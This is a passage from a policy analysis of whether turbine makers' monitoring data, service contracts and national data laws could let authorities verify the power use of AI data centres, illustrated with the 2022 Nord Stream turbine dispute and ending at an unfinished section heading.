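An operator could also do all the work with its own staff, so no outside service company would have a record of hours or load. Thomas does not identify an AI site that clearly works this way. But a fleet the size of xAI's would probably keep a full-time crew busy, and an operator that wanted to keep its load private could accept the extra cost.

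### How the turbine shortage brings in more suppliers

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries control roughly 80% of the market for the largest and most efficient gas turbines. Customers may have to wait until the early 2030s for one. Only one of the on-site projects in Thomas's analysis plans to use these large turbines, and the others have turned to smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells.

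*U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos) puts American gas power in development for data centres at 189 GW. Engines account for 45 GW of that, more than three times the amount six months earlier, according to Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (2026). The Italian turbine maker Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Boom Supersonic, which had never supplied a power product, has sold 29 turbines to Crusoe.

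More suppliers mean more companies for an authority to approach, but the number is still manageable. Thomas attributes 94% of the equipment he could identify to five makers: Caterpillar, GE Vernova, Bloom, INNIO and ProEnergy. Based on his figures, he identified the maker for about 27 GW of the roughly 90 GW planned. The remaining projects may not have chosen their equipment yet.

The shift to engines should make it easier to track load from running hours alone. A new maker may want more data from its machines than an established one does. Boom, for example, has no fleet history to predict faults from, so it has a strong reason to monitor its first customers closely.

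### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation for their data centres and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades. The pledge is voluntary and has no binding enforcement, according to POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*.

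A company can keep the pledge without putting any turbines on site. Google, for example, has contracted for more than 7.8 GW of new generation for the Texas grid. xAI, by contrast, committed to developing 1.2 GW as the main power source for Colossus and said it would do the same for every additional data centre. Laura Thoms of the environmental law group Earthjustice, which is helping to sue xAI over its turbines, told AFP she fears the pledge will speed up the building of on-site gas plants (*AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*, 2026).

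She may be right, but the pledge's effect is hard to separate from an existing trend. Developers announced nearly 57 GW of on-site capacity in 2025, before the pledge existed.

Two of the pledge's terms would make supplier records harder to interpret. The companies agree to pay for contracted power whether or not they use it, so a payment is not evidence that the computers are on. They also agree to work with grid operators to make backup generation available in emergencies. A data centre's backup generator might run for days because the region was short of power, and the generator's service company could mistake this for a change at the site.

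On-site generation will probably power more of the industry by the end of the decade. Haubert (2026) cites in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* a prediction by the energy analytics company Enverus that on-site power will serve 22.5 GW of new American data-centre demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of the expected additions. Even if all of these on-site generators sent data to a service company, turbine and engine suppliers could not directly observe the other 64%.

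### China

International totals don't show whether any Chinese AI data centre runs on gas turbines. BloombergNEF's latest count has 181 GW of gas generation proposed alongside data centres worldwide, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). China's share of the remaining 16 GW is unclear. BloombergNEF based its March count on permits, news reports and company announcements, which may well be harder for outsiders to find in China. A low count for China would therefore be weak evidence that such sites don't exist.

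There are other reasons to expect few of them. China has expanded its grid very quickly, so the wait for a connection is probably shorter than in the United States. It also imports a large share of its gas. China has 24 GW of gas plants under construction, according to Martos, but many of these presumably supply the grid rather than a single site.

If a Chinese AI company wanted turbines, it could probably buy them from a domestic firm and have that firm maintain them. China's three big turbine manufacturers have all worked with foreign partners: Shanghai Electric with Siemens and later Ansaldo, Dongfang Electric with Mitsubishi, and Harbin Electric with GE. Some of this work has gone through joint ventures in China. It is unclear whether any of these firms or ventures services turbines at an AI site.

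The foreign partner's access to operating data would depend on who held the service contract. If a Chinese firm or joint venture held it, the partner might see only orders for the parts it still made, which could suggest heavy use but would not show load. GE's long-term agreement for the power plant in Nanjing shows that a foreign maker can also service a Chinese plant under its own contract. The maker could then receive operating hours and perhaps output, as it would elsewhere. Foreign makers and their joint ventures also sell backup diesel generators in China, but records from those generators would mainly cover tests and power cuts.

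An authority outside China should assume that foreign makers can see almost none of the country's AI load unless a specific contract or monitoring record shows otherwise.

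## Who controls the monitoring data

Even if a service company holds an AI site's load history, an authority still has to obtain it. The company's power to collect the data is separate from its power to use them for maintenance, disclose them to a government or stop their transmission. At the ten-turbine site, the maker might be free to study every reading for years but forbidden to share them with a regulator. The operator might be able to end the arrangement at any time by disconnecting the link.

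### What the maker may collect and use

Most service contracts are secret, but public procurement law sometimes forces a company to publish one. Latvenergo's *Maintenance and Services Agreement for TPP-2 Gas Turbines* (2025) requires GE Vernova to service two gas turbines at a heat and power plant near Riga, Latvia, for ten years. It allows GE Vernova to gather and use data on the performance of the turbines and the plant as it sees fit, as long as it doesn't tell anyone outside its group of companies that a particular piece of data came from Latvenergo.

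GE Vernova can therefore use the Riga readings to improve its fault-detection software, or tell other customers how that turbine model ages. It can't tell an outsider that a particular load curve came from Latvenergo. An authority checking an AI site needs that link between the data and the site. Under a clause like this one, a maker could perhaps give a government the combined load of all the AI sites it services in a country without naming any customer. But if it serviced only one such site there, the total would identify the site.

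Siemens Energy's terms similarly allow it to collect, use, modify and copy any data it receives through its services for its own business purposes, as long as it complies with the law and respects the customer's intellectual property (Siemens Energy, 2024).

GE Vernova told NERC that it may send, process and store information outside the United States unless a contract or regulation restricts this, and that customers can ask for limits on where the data go and who handles them. An AI company buying dozens of turbines and wanting to keep its load private would probably ask for such limits. Outsiders might never know, because companies tend to keep these details confidential. In the Riga contract, for example, the appendix on the monitoring system is secret.

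### Disclosure that the law requires

The Riga contract allows either company to disclose confidential information when a law or valid legal process requires it. If a regulator ordered GE Vernova to hand over Latvenergo's operating records, GE Vernova would have to notify Latvenergo first and cooperate reasonably in attempts to keep the records confidential. Latvenergo could also ask a court for an injunction to enforce the confidentiality terms.

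The supplier's warning to its customer about the order might do little harm at a declared site, but at an undeclared site it would give the operator time to stop the turbines or contest the order. A legislature could forbid the supplier to give this warning, as some laws do in criminal investigations. Such a law would normally override the supplier's duty to give notice, because that duty comes only from the contract.

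The contract's confidentiality rules apply only to information that one of the companies has labelled confidential. Sensor readings sent automatically may have no label unless the companies have agreed on one for the whole stream. The ban on identifying Latvenergo would still cover unlabelled readings. That ban has no exception for legal demands, but a binding law would normally override it.

An authority also could not simply wait for the confidentiality to expire, because it lasts until two years after the contract ends or four years after the disclosure, whichever is later. If the contract runs its full term, a reading labelled confidential in 2026 would remain protected until December 2037.

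Siemens Energy's *General Terms and Conditions for Service* (2021), written for its Swiss business, are stricter. Siemens Energy promises to keep what it learns from a customer confidential indefinitely, and the exceptions don't include disclosure required by law. A separate clause lets it share data with its associated companies to meet legal requirements, but doesn't mention giving data to a government. A Swiss authority with the legal power to demand the records could presumably still get them.

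Under either contract, a supplier would probably risk a breach if it volunteered a named customer's load data in response to a request it was not legally required to answer. An authority that wanted to rely on suppliers would therefore need the operator's consent or a law that compelled suppliers to answer.

### Who can stop the flow

Siemens Energy's 2021 terms require the customer to provide the transmission devices and network connections that remote service needs, as well as access to the equipment. If the customer doesn't, Siemens Energy can charge for the resulting costs. An AI company might accept those charges to keep its data private. At Riga, Latvenergo's own staff do the routine maintenance, including replacing sensors, so GE Vernova depends on them for good readings.

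The supplier can stop the service too. Under the same 2021 terms, Siemens Energy can suspend work if a customer is more than three months late in paying, and it is not obliged to perform when sanctions or export rules prevent it.

An authority has no say in any of this because it isn't a party to the contract. The provisions of the Riga agreement, with narrow exceptions, benefit only the two companies. A government that wanted the data to keep flowing could make a working connection a condition of the site's operating permit, so that the operator would risk losing the permit by disconnecting.

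### The EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, limits what makers and operators can agree. It covers connected products, meaning goods that generate data about their use and can transmit that data. *Data Act Quick Guide* lists industrial machinery among these products and explains that the Act also binds makers outside the EU if they market their products there. A monitored gas turbine that an American company sold to a data centre in Germany would plausibly be covered.

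The main rights to the data belong to the user, the company that owns or rents the machine. Fraunhofer CINES's *The challenge of digitalization* gives the example of wind turbine operators, who are entitled to all the data their turbines generate, including the detailed sensor data used for maintenance. The operator of a gas turbine should be in the same position. If a separate power company owns the turbines at an AI site, that company is the user, and the AI company may have no rights to the data.

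According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the Act doesn't cover derived data that result from additional investment in analysis. The Act would therefore cover a reading of generator output but might not cover a load estimate from GE's digital twin.

A user can also have the maker send the data to a third party, continuously and in real time where feasible. This provision of the Act would help an authority most. The operator of the ten-turbine site could instruct the maker to send inspectors the output data from all ten turbines, and the maker would generally have to comply, subject to safeguards for trade secrets. This depends on the operator's consent, so it suits a declared site whose owner wants to prove something to inspectors.

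The Act gives the maker much less freedom to share data on its own initiative. Article 4 allows it to use non-personal readings only under a contract with the user. Even then, it may not use them to learn about the user's finances, production methods or use of the machine in a way that could harm the user's commercial position. It may pass the readings to third parties only to fulfil that contract. A maker that volunteered an AI company's load curve to a government would probably break the rule on third parties.

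Public bodies can also obtain the data, but only when they have an "exceptional need". A public emergency, such as a natural disaster or a major cyberattack, is one example. If an AI system at an unknown location were causing an emergency like this, a government could plausibly use this power to ask turbine makers which of their customers' sites were running.

Outside an emergency, the body must show that it lacks specific data for a public-interest task set out in law and has exhausted other ways of getting them, including buying them and passing new legislation. The Act also excludes bodies whose work is to investigate or prosecute offences, which might rule out a regulator looking for illegal training runs.

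Routine monitoring of AI sites doesn't fit these conditions. The Act's preamble describes exceptional needs as unforeseeable and limited in time, unlike planned or periodic needs. A monthly request for the load of every large AI facility would be both planned and periodic. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed restricting the power to public emergencies, which would remove the limited power to request data outside them.

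An EU government that wanted monthly figures would therefore need a separate law. The EU's energy-efficiency rules set a precedent by requiring data centres of 500 kW or more to report their energy use each year. Operators supply those figures themselves, so a law on turbine data would have to extend the reporting duty to their service companies.

### Russia's attempt to bring turbine data home

Russia treated foreign monitoring of its gas turbines as a national security issue, and in 2015 its Energy Ministry planned to end it. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the ministry attributed about 70% of the turbines monitored from abroad to Siemens and GE, and the rest to Alstom, Solar Turbines, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Rolls-Royce. UNIAN describes Siemens and GE as the turbines' owners, but the context suggests that they were the makers.

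Siemens, Alstom and GE had no remote monitoring centres in Russia, so data from their turbines went to the country each turbine came from. The ministry justified the plan by saying that only Russian companies should have access to strategically important information.

Officials were also worried about losing control of the machines. Realnoe Vremya's *At cyber crossroads*, an article that the Russian newspaper labels as partnership material, reports that the ministry asked in 2015 whether a maker could take over a turbine through its data link and was assured that the transmission was safe. Officials raised the concern again in 2017, after a foreign company's turbines were delivered to Crimea and new sanctions followed. Deputy Energy Minister Andrey Cherezov said that sending data abroad made it possible to control or even disable power equipment remotely. The ministry then proposed that all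 suppliers go through special certification and disclose their equipment's control codes.

Cherezov's claim isn't true of plants that send their readings out through a one-way data diode. But a diode doesn't address the ministry's earlier objection that foreigners had the information at all.

To solve this, the ministry signed Order 1015 in November 2018. The order, *Об утверждении требований в отношении базовых (обязательных) функций и информационной безопасности объектов* (Минэнерго России, 2018), took effect in August 2019. It applies to monitoring systems on gas turbines of more than 25 MW and on large transformers (the thresholds are 110,000 volts and 63 megavolt-amperes), among other equipment. If a Russian AI site counted as a power facility, the order would cover 30 MW turbines there. It would not cover turbines like Vantage's in Virginia, which average 16.5 MW, or the small gas engines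 that many AI developers now buy.

Under paragraph 23, the infrastructure that collects, stores and transmits the monitoring data must be in Russia. Paragraph 27 lists sources of threat for operators to consider when they plan their security, including competitors, criminals and the companies that develop or make the hardware and software. Operators must also obtain a certificate of compliance before putting a monitoring system into service.

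Because paragraph 23 doesn't mention processing, Polezhaev and Zavedenskaya conclude in *Analytic note. Review of the order of the Ministry of Energy* that a company could still process the data outside Russia. But the ministry had confirmed that the certificate must also cover the service company's processing server, and the two analysts think a server abroad cannot be certified. Russian controls on the import and export of encryption equipment would cause further difficulty. If the analysts are right, the certification rule achieves much of what the 2015 plan intended, although the order doesn't openly ban foreign analysis.

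Polezhaev and Zavedenskaya also report that the ministry applied the order to systems that monitor a machine but cannot control it. This is consistent with the ministry's 2015 objection to foreigners having the information.

It is less clear what changed at the power plants. Some Russian monitoring existed before the order took effect. The Russian company ROTEC launched its Prana system in 2018, and by early 2019 the system was connected to 3.5 GW of equipment, less than 2% of Russia's generating capacity. At about the same time, a power plant in Kazan was using GE's Predix software to monitor a new GE turbine. Evgeny Grabchak, an Energy Ministry official, said the state did not intend to ban foreign software completely.

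There seems to be little public evidence of how many foreign-made turbines moved to certified Russian systems after August 2019. GE reportedly closed monitoring access in 2023, which implies that some plants were still using its service until then, perhaps through servers in Russia.

Russia could move the servers more easily than replace the makers' knowledge. The ministry estimated that up to 70% of the country's gas turbines were imported, a separate figure from the 70% in its 2015 count. Stanislav Gydenov, the head of the engineering company Sitienergo, told Realnoe Vremya that an ordinary Siemens turbine was a "black box" to most Russian specialists. He also said his company had started such turbines with its own software after their warranty expired, so an operator could sometimes manage without the maker.

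Where the data are stored affects which government can demand them. When the only complete record is on a Russian server, Russian officials can order the operator to produce it or keep it secret. A foreign government can only press the turbine maker to hand over whatever copy the maker still receives.

### China's export rules and Chinese-made equipment

China's restrictions depend more on the sensitivity of the data than on the size of the machine. Its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, creates a category called "important data", which is broadly data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before sending important data abroad.

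The government eased this requirement in March 2024. A company now has to apply for the assessment only if the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that its data are important. Vibration readings from one turbine at a paper mill might therefore leave the country without an assessment. Officials could easily classify the load history of a large AI facility as important, and they could do so after a service contract had begun.

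Article 36 of the same law obstructs verification more directly. It forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the Chinese authorities' approval. A joint venture that serviced turbines in Shanghai could lawfully send routine maintenance data to its foreign partner and still have to refuse a foreign investigator's request.

Western governments have similar worries about Chinese equipment. Lithuania's parliament voted in November 2024 to bar Chinese manufacturers from remote access to the control systems of solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kW. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Inverters convert direct current to alternating current, and manufacturers often connect to them remotely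 for updates and maintenance. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and didn't establish that anyone had used the devices to cause harm.

Transformers have raised the same fear. In 2019, the US government took a large Chinese-built transformer that had arrived at the port of Houston to Sandia National Laboratories, but apparently never published what it found. Transformers have far fewer electronics than inverters, so there is less to control remotely, but current readings from a transformer feeding an AI data hall would show the hall's load.

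Russia, China, Lithuania and the United States have all treated a foreign supplier's access to their power equipment as a security risk, though their measures differ considerably. Most of the public debate is about sabotage, but a foreign government that wanted to verify AI activity would be asking for the monitoring data itself.

### A domestic regulator

A supplier is most likely to be able to share its data when the site, the service company and the regulator are in the same country. That country's legislature can require the company to report, and can protect it from claims by its customer for doing so. At Riga, a Latvian regulator could approach the Latvian branch of the Swiss company that signed the contract, even though some of the data may be held elsewhere.

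Regulators already receive some related documents. Utah's utility regulator has on file the *Amended and Restated Power Purchase Agreement* (2026), a contract for on-site generation at a data centre in Eagle Mountain. The public copy is redacted, but the regulator presumably has the full text. It would still need a legal basis other than the filed contract to demand monthly load readings.

A domestic regulator can therefore reasonably assume that a supplier may pass on what it sees, provided the country has passed the necessary law. The regulator could also use that law to get the same readings from the operator, so the supplier's copy would mainly serve as a check.

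### An allied state

Monitoring data is harder for a government to obtain when the site is in another country. For example, an American authority might want to know the load of an AI site in Latvia where GE Vernova services the turbines on the Riga terms. Those terms let the Swiss company share named data with the rest of its group, including the American parent. If the parent had the records, a US court might be able to order it to produce them.

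The contract's exception for legally required disclosure doesn't specify which country's law counts, so GE Vernova could argue that an American order qualified. The site's operator would receive notice and could go to court. The operator could also argue that the Data Act prevented GE Vernova from passing the readings to a third party. GE Vernova might then face contradictory duties under American and EU law.

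Two friendly governments would have simpler options. Latvia could collect the data under its own law and share them with the United States by agreement, or the operator could consent in writing to the maker reporting to both governments. Either method would take longer to set up than a court order, but the maker wouldn't have to break one country's law to comply with the other's.

### A rival state

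For a site in a rival state, an authority should assume the turbine maker might not share the data. A maker that obeyed an American order for load data stored in China could expose its Chinese staff and business to penalties under Article 36. If it refused, it could face penalties in the United States. Many makers would try to avoid both risks by leaving the data with a local joint venture and keeping no copy abroad.

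A treaty could change this if the host state gave standing approval for the disclosure and kept it in force. Even then, a treaty covering only turbine makers would reveal little, because Western makers probably see almost none of China's AI load and Chinese makers supply little of the on-site generation at American AI sites.

A government could instead get the data secretly from a cooperative supplier. The supplier's staff would be taking a serious legal risk, and the information might be valuable once or twice. If the arrangement came to light, other governments would have the same reason to move monitoring onto their own territory that Russia gave in 2015. The authority could then lose data that site operators had been sharing openly.

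## Whether the supplier's picture can be trusted

An authority that has lawfully obtained a supplier's records still has to decide whether to believe them. The records can fail in three ways: the data can stop arriving, they can be accurate but cover only some of the equipment, or they can be false because a sensor is faulty or somebody has altered a reading.

Suppose all ten turbines at the hypothetical site are delivering 25 MW each, for a total of 250 MW. If the data stop, the supplier has no current figure for load. If it receives data from only eight turbines, it sees 200 MW and may mistake that for the whole site's output. If the data are false, it might see 80 MW. The supplier will notice that a feed has stopped, even if it can't tell why. Incomplete or false data can go unnoticed for much longer because the figures look normal.

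Most false readings are probably accidental. Probes degrade in hot exhaust, and a technician who replaces a sensor can enter the wrong scale. GE's technicians check the sensor first when an alarm comes in, so they will tend to suspect the instrument before the operator.

### Evidence collected for another purpose

Engineers looking for a fault mostly care about change. If an output reading is always 3% too high, they can still see a turbine losing efficiency from month to month, so they have little reason to correct the error. But the error matters to an authority, which needs to know the actual output. At a load of 200 MW, 3% is 6 MW, enough for about 4,600 H100s at 131 MW per 100,000 chips.

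The supplier may also never ask what caused a gap of a few hours in the monitoring data, because it makes almost no difference to a maintenance plan. An inspector checking that a site has stayed off would want an explanation for every gap.

The larger weakness is that the operator controls the building, the local network and the link to the monitoring centre, and its own staff may replace the sensors. Unlike a sealed billing meter, a turbine's instruments usually have nothing to show an inspector whether anyone has adjusted them, and nobody has calibrated them for an inspector's use. The supplier may also be reluctant to accuse a customer who pays it millions of dollars a year.

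On the other hand, an operator that sends false readings puts its own machines at risk. The supplier's engineers could miss a failing bearing, or tell the operator to open a healthy turbine. The supplier might also refuse to pay under its guarantees if it discovered the data were wrong. At a site without a grid connection, a turbine failure can stop the computers, which cost far more than the turbine.

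These risks would probably deter an operator from falsifying data for years. They matter less to an operator that has its own experienced engineers or only needs to hide a three-month run.

### Checking one record against another

False data are also hard to keep consistent, because a turbine's hours, fuel, wear and output are physically connected. A 30 MW turbine that ran for 300 hours can't have produced much more than 9,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). Its hot parts also shouldn't show 8,000 hours of wear, although wear varies too much to reveal a small difference in hours.

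Fuel gives a more precise check, because an analyst can compare the output estimated from fuel and efficiency with the output that the service company recorded. Suppose the service company's data show eight turbines at the hypothetical site delivering 10 MW each throughout a 30-day month, or 80 MW in total. The gas company's meter shows that the site burned 389,000 MWh of fuel energy in the same month. At an efficiency of 37%, that much fuel would generate:

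389,000 MWh × 0.37 ≈ 144,000 MWh

144,000 MWh / 720 hours = 200 MW

The analyst should try a lower efficiency before suspecting anyone, because turbines are less efficient at part load. At 25%, a plausible value for a turbine at a third of its maximum output, the fuel would still generate an average of 135 MW. The efficiency would have to be below 15% for the 80 MW figure to be right.

The mismatch shows that some of the data is wrong or incomplete. The output readings may be false, the gas meter may be faulty, or the site may be burning the extra gas in a generator that the service company doesn't monitor. The authority would have to visit the site or get more records to find out which.

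Small errors would go undetected. An efficiency anywhere from 35% to 38% would put the output between 189 and 205 MW, and the 16 MW difference is enough to run about 12,000 H100s.

The check also depends on who supplied the figures. A gas company's meter readings, a workshop's inspection report and a service company's hour count come from three businesses, and an operator would find it hard to influence all of them. If the operator supplied every figure itself, agreement between the figures would show only that the operator had been consistent.

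### Portovaya in the summer of 2022

A dispute between Siemens Energy and Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, shows how much a maker can establish when its customer gives a different account. Gazprom's Portovaya compressor station, on the Gulf of Finland, pumped gas into Nord Stream 1, the pipeline under the Baltic Sea to Germany. Its six 52 MW and two 27 MW gas turbines drove compressors instead of generators. Rolls-Royce made the turbines, and Siemens took over that business in 2014, according to OE Digital's *Nord Stream Turbine Tension Puts Focus on Gas Pipeline Parts*.

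From June 2022, Gazprom cut the flow in stages. It said that Western sanctions had interrupted the maintenance of the turbines, while many Europeans saw the cuts as retaliation for the sanctions that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Stern, Yafimava and Ason (2024), in *The Uniper-Gazprom Arbitration Ruling*, give the full flow as 167 million cubic metres a day. The pipeline needed five of the large turbines to reach full capacity, according to S&P Global's *Russia reiterates demand for Nord Stream gas turbine sanctions assurances* (2022), so each accounted for about 33.4 million. Dividing the flow by that figure gives the number of large turbines it would have required:

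| Gazprom's cuts in 2022 | Flow, million cubic metres a day | Equivalent number of large turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 June | 167 | 5.0 |
| 14 June | 100 | 3.0 |
| 16 June | 67 | 2.0 |
| 27 July | 33 | 1.0 |
| 31 August | 0 | 0 |

The results fit what Gazprom said about its turbines. Interfax (2022), a Russian news agency, reported on 25 July that two were running and that the pipeline was at 40% of capacity. After one of the two stopped on 27 July, the flow was at 20%.

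Nobody needed Siemens Energy to establish that the station had stopped pumping at the end of August, because the pipeline's website published the flow and buyers in Germany would have noticed that their gas hadn't arrived. S&P Global's *EU slams Nord Stream gas link closure* (2022) reports that on 2 September the website's figures for planned deliveries suggested gas would flow again the next day, but the measured flow on 3 September was zero.

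The date of the August stoppage is plausible as well. According to Gas Strategies (2022), Gazprom said that Siemens's technical documents call for maintenance every 1,000 hours. Gas started flowing again on 21 July after the pipeline's annual maintenance and stopped 41 days (984 hours) later, on 31 August. If crews serviced the last working turbine during the July stoppage and it then ran continuously, it was almost exactly due for its next maintenance.

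This evidence shows what the turbines did, but not why. The flow would have fallen by the same steps if Gazprom had switched off working turbines. A three-day service also can't explain why the pipeline stayed shut afterwards. To judge Gazprom's reasons, an outsider had to know the turbines' condition, and Siemens Energy seemed the obvious company to ask.

### What Siemens Energy had seen

On 27 July, Siemens Energy said that it had no access to the turbines on site and had received no damage reports from Gazprom, so it had to assume that the turbines were operating normally (Steitz and Alkousaa, 2022, *Siemens Energy says it has no damage reports from Gazprom*). The company didn't refer to any live readings.

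Two days later, Gazprom's deputy chief executive, Vitaly Markelov, said that Gazprom had sent Siemens's Russian office ten written complaints about engine failures and that Siemens had resolved only a quarter of them (Interfax, *Gazprom requires guarantees of non-application of EU, U.K. sanctions*, 2022). In August, he said that three of the turbines had suffered 11 emergency failures in May and June and were out of use. He also said that Siemens's engineers were free to visit the station.

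Both companies may have been telling the literal truth about the reports. Several Siemens companies were involved. The service contract was with a British unit, a Canadian one owned the workshop, Gazprom had written to the Russian office, and Siemens Energy in Germany made the public statements. "Damage report" may also have meant something narrower than "complaint". But if Markelov's account of the failures was right, the assumption that the turbines were operating normally was badly wrong.

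A working monitoring link would probably have shown Siemens Energy any emergency shutdowns, but the public statements don't reveal whether the Portovaya station ever had such a link. The case therefore tests what a maker knows from its designs, workshop and correspondence, and can't show how well a live feed would have performed.

On 2 September, Gazprom announced that an inspection had found oil leaking from the last working turbine. According to the announcement, quoted in Interfax's *Maintenance on Nord Stream 1 turbine shows defects* (2022), oil had appeared around the cable joints of two shaft-speed sensors and in a control cabinet outside the turbine's casing. Gazprom published a photograph and said that Siemens representatives had taken part in the inspection and signed a document confirming the leak. It added that Rostekhnadzor, the Russian safety regulator, had warned that the turbine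 could not run safely.

Siemens Energy answered the same day that leaks of this type don't normally affect a turbine's operation, that crews can seal them on site, and that such leaks had not led to shutdowns before, according to Steitz (2022), in *Siemens Energy*. The company was not under contract to do the maintenance but was ready to help, and the station had enough other turbines to keep Nord Stream 1 running. As of ten that evening, Siemens Energy was not involved in the work and had no service request from Gazprom, according to CGTN's *Siemens Energy cannot immediately confirm Gazprom's statement on Nord Stream 1* (2022).

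In the statements that news agencies carried, Siemens Energy did not deny that there was oil on the turbine, but disputed that this was a reason to shut it down. A Siemens engineer could have signed the inspection document to confirm a leak without agreeing that the turbine had to stay off, so a signature would prove less than Gazprom implied. The signature is harder to reconcile with Siemens Energy's statement that it was not involved. Staff from another Siemens company may have attended, or engineers may have watched the inspection without an order to do any work, but the published statements don't confirm either explanation.

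According to the Cyprus Mail, Gazprom quoted Siemens Energy on 5 September as saying that only a specialised repair company could eliminate the causes of the leak. That may be compatible with sealing the leak on site, since a crew can often seal a leak temporarily and leave the permanent repair for the workshop. Gazprom argued that the law required it to stop in any case, because the leak risked a fire or explosion (TASS's *Oil leak is system failure of Siemens units at Nord Stream*).

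### What the maker's knowledge settled

Siemens Energy was the best source on its own orders. It could check whether Gazprom had asked it to repair the turbine, although a full answer would have had to cover every Siemens company that dealt with the station. A turbine maker can give an authority similar evidence about an AI site, such as that the operator has ordered no parts or has turned away a service crew.

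Siemens Energy's view of the leak is good evidence about turbines of that type, because the company had overhauled these machines and knew how similar leaks had turned out. It had much less evidence about this particular leak. BusinessLIVE (2022) quotes its statement of 6 September, in which the company assessed only "the finding communicated to us", using information it had received over the previous weekend. That information seems to have come from Gazprom. A fuller version of the statement from Reuters adds that the assessment held "until further notice", which left the company room to revise it.

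Germany's network regulator also said the defects were no reason to stop operating, according to RFE/RL's *German Regulator And Siemens Dispute Russian Claims About Nord Stream Disruption*. The regulator's view may not have been independent of Siemens Energy's, because it had no obvious way to examine the turbine itself. Rostekhnadzor could have examined the turbine, but it answered to the Russian government.

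The claim about spare turbines is weaker. Markelov had accounted for seven of the eight. One was at a Siemens site in Germany after its overhaul in Canada, three needed factory repairs, and three were out of use with faults. Siemens Energy said enough others were available, but five weeks earlier it had said it had no access to the station. It knew which turbines Rolls-Royce and Siemens had supplied and which had been through its workshop. Unless it had regained access, it could only infer which would start. An authority that relied on a turbine maker's records of an AI site would have the same problem.

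Siemens Energy could not show what Gazprom intended, and the most persuasive evidence of Gazprom's intentions came from other sources. Gazprom had refused to take back the overhauled turbine, saying it needed assurances about sanctions, although Siemens Energy said it was ready to ship. People familiar with the Russian leadership's thinking said the Kremlin was using the disruptions to pressure the EU, according to Gulf Times. These are strong reasons to doubt Gazprom's explanation, but we can learn little from them about the condition of the turbines. Jonathan Stern, a gas specialist at the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, complained in August that neither company was giving outsiders the information they needed about the maintenance schedule.

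A later arbitration didn't settle the dispute over the oil leak. Gazprom had told its customers that events beyond its control, at first the maintenance problems at Portovaya, excused it from delivering gas. In June 2024, a tribunal awarded the German gas company Uniper more than €13 billion for gas it hadn't received since mid-2022. The award suggests the tribunal rejected the excuse. But nobody has published the ruling, and Stern and colleagues see strong signs that Gazprom took no part in the case. If so, the tribunal never heard the two sides argue about the leak.

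Gazprom wanted the world to believe that its turbines at Portovaya couldn't run, whereas an operator breaking a limit on AI would want to hide that its turbines were running. Despite this important difference, the turbine maker could easily be in a similar position at an AI site. Its engineers would know the machine well but have no recent readings from it, and someone would have to decide what the missing readings meant.

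### What a silent feed means

Siemens Energy treated the absence of damage reports as a sign that the turbines were fine. An authority might make the opposite mistake and treat a feed that has stopped sending data as proof that the operator is hiding something. How suspicious it should be depends on how often honest operators' feeds stop too.

Suppose that 1% of AI sites are breaking a rule and that 80% of those cut their feed. In the same month, 5% of honest sites lose theirs because of network faults, maintenance or unpaid bills. All three figures are invented. Out of 1,000 sites, 10 are violators and 8 of them go silent. Of the 990 honest sites, about 50 go silent. The chance that a silent site is a violator is:

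(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.008 / 0.0575 ≈ 14%

A silent feed raises the chance of a violation from 1% to 14%. That is a good reason to contact the operator, but about six out of seven silent sites have no violation, so a penalty based on silence alone would usually punish an innocent company. A working feed lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.2%, which is mildly reassuring even before anyone looks at the readings.

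The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Sites that are violators | Violators that go silent | Honest sites that go silent | Chance that a silent site is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |

An authority can make outages at honest sites rarer, though it can't easily change how many operators break the rules or how those operators behave. If operators had to keep a backup link and announce planned disconnections in advance, unexplained silence at honest sites might fall from 5% to 1%. A silent site would then have a 45% chance of being a violator.

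A second silent month adds limited evidence of a violation because honest sites can stay silent too. A broken link can go unrepaired, and an operator that has cancelled its monitoring service will be silent every month. If half of the honest sites that lost their feed were still silent a month later, the chance of a violation would be only 24%, assuming that silent violators stayed silent. If honest outages were instead independent from one month to the next, only 0.25% of honest sites would be silent for two months in a row, and the chance would rise to 76%.

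The calculation also assumes that feeds fail independently. If the monitoring centre has a fault, or the maker leaves the country, every feed stops at once, at honest and dishonest sites alike, so the chance that any one of them is a violator stays at 1%.

Asking operators to restore the feed would make continued silence much stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose 90% of the silent honest sites restored it within a week and none of the violators did. About five honest sites and eight violators would remain, so each site still silent would have a 62% chance of being a violator, and an inspection would be easy to justify.

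A violator could also finish its run and then reconnect, so the authority should ask for the missing readings as well as a working link. The site's collection computer may still hold them, since GE's early version kept the last month of data. Because that computer is on the operator's premises, the authority would want to compare the recovered readings with the gas company's meter for the same days.

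## Withdrawal of service as pressure: Russia since 2022

A maker that leaves a country can lose the ability to monitor every turbine it services there, even if the operators are honest. Siemens Energy and GE stopped servicing turbines in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Their withdrawal also tests whether a government, instead of asking a maker what a site is doing, could put pressure on the operator by ordering the maker to stop work there until the operator gave in.

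### How Siemens Energy left

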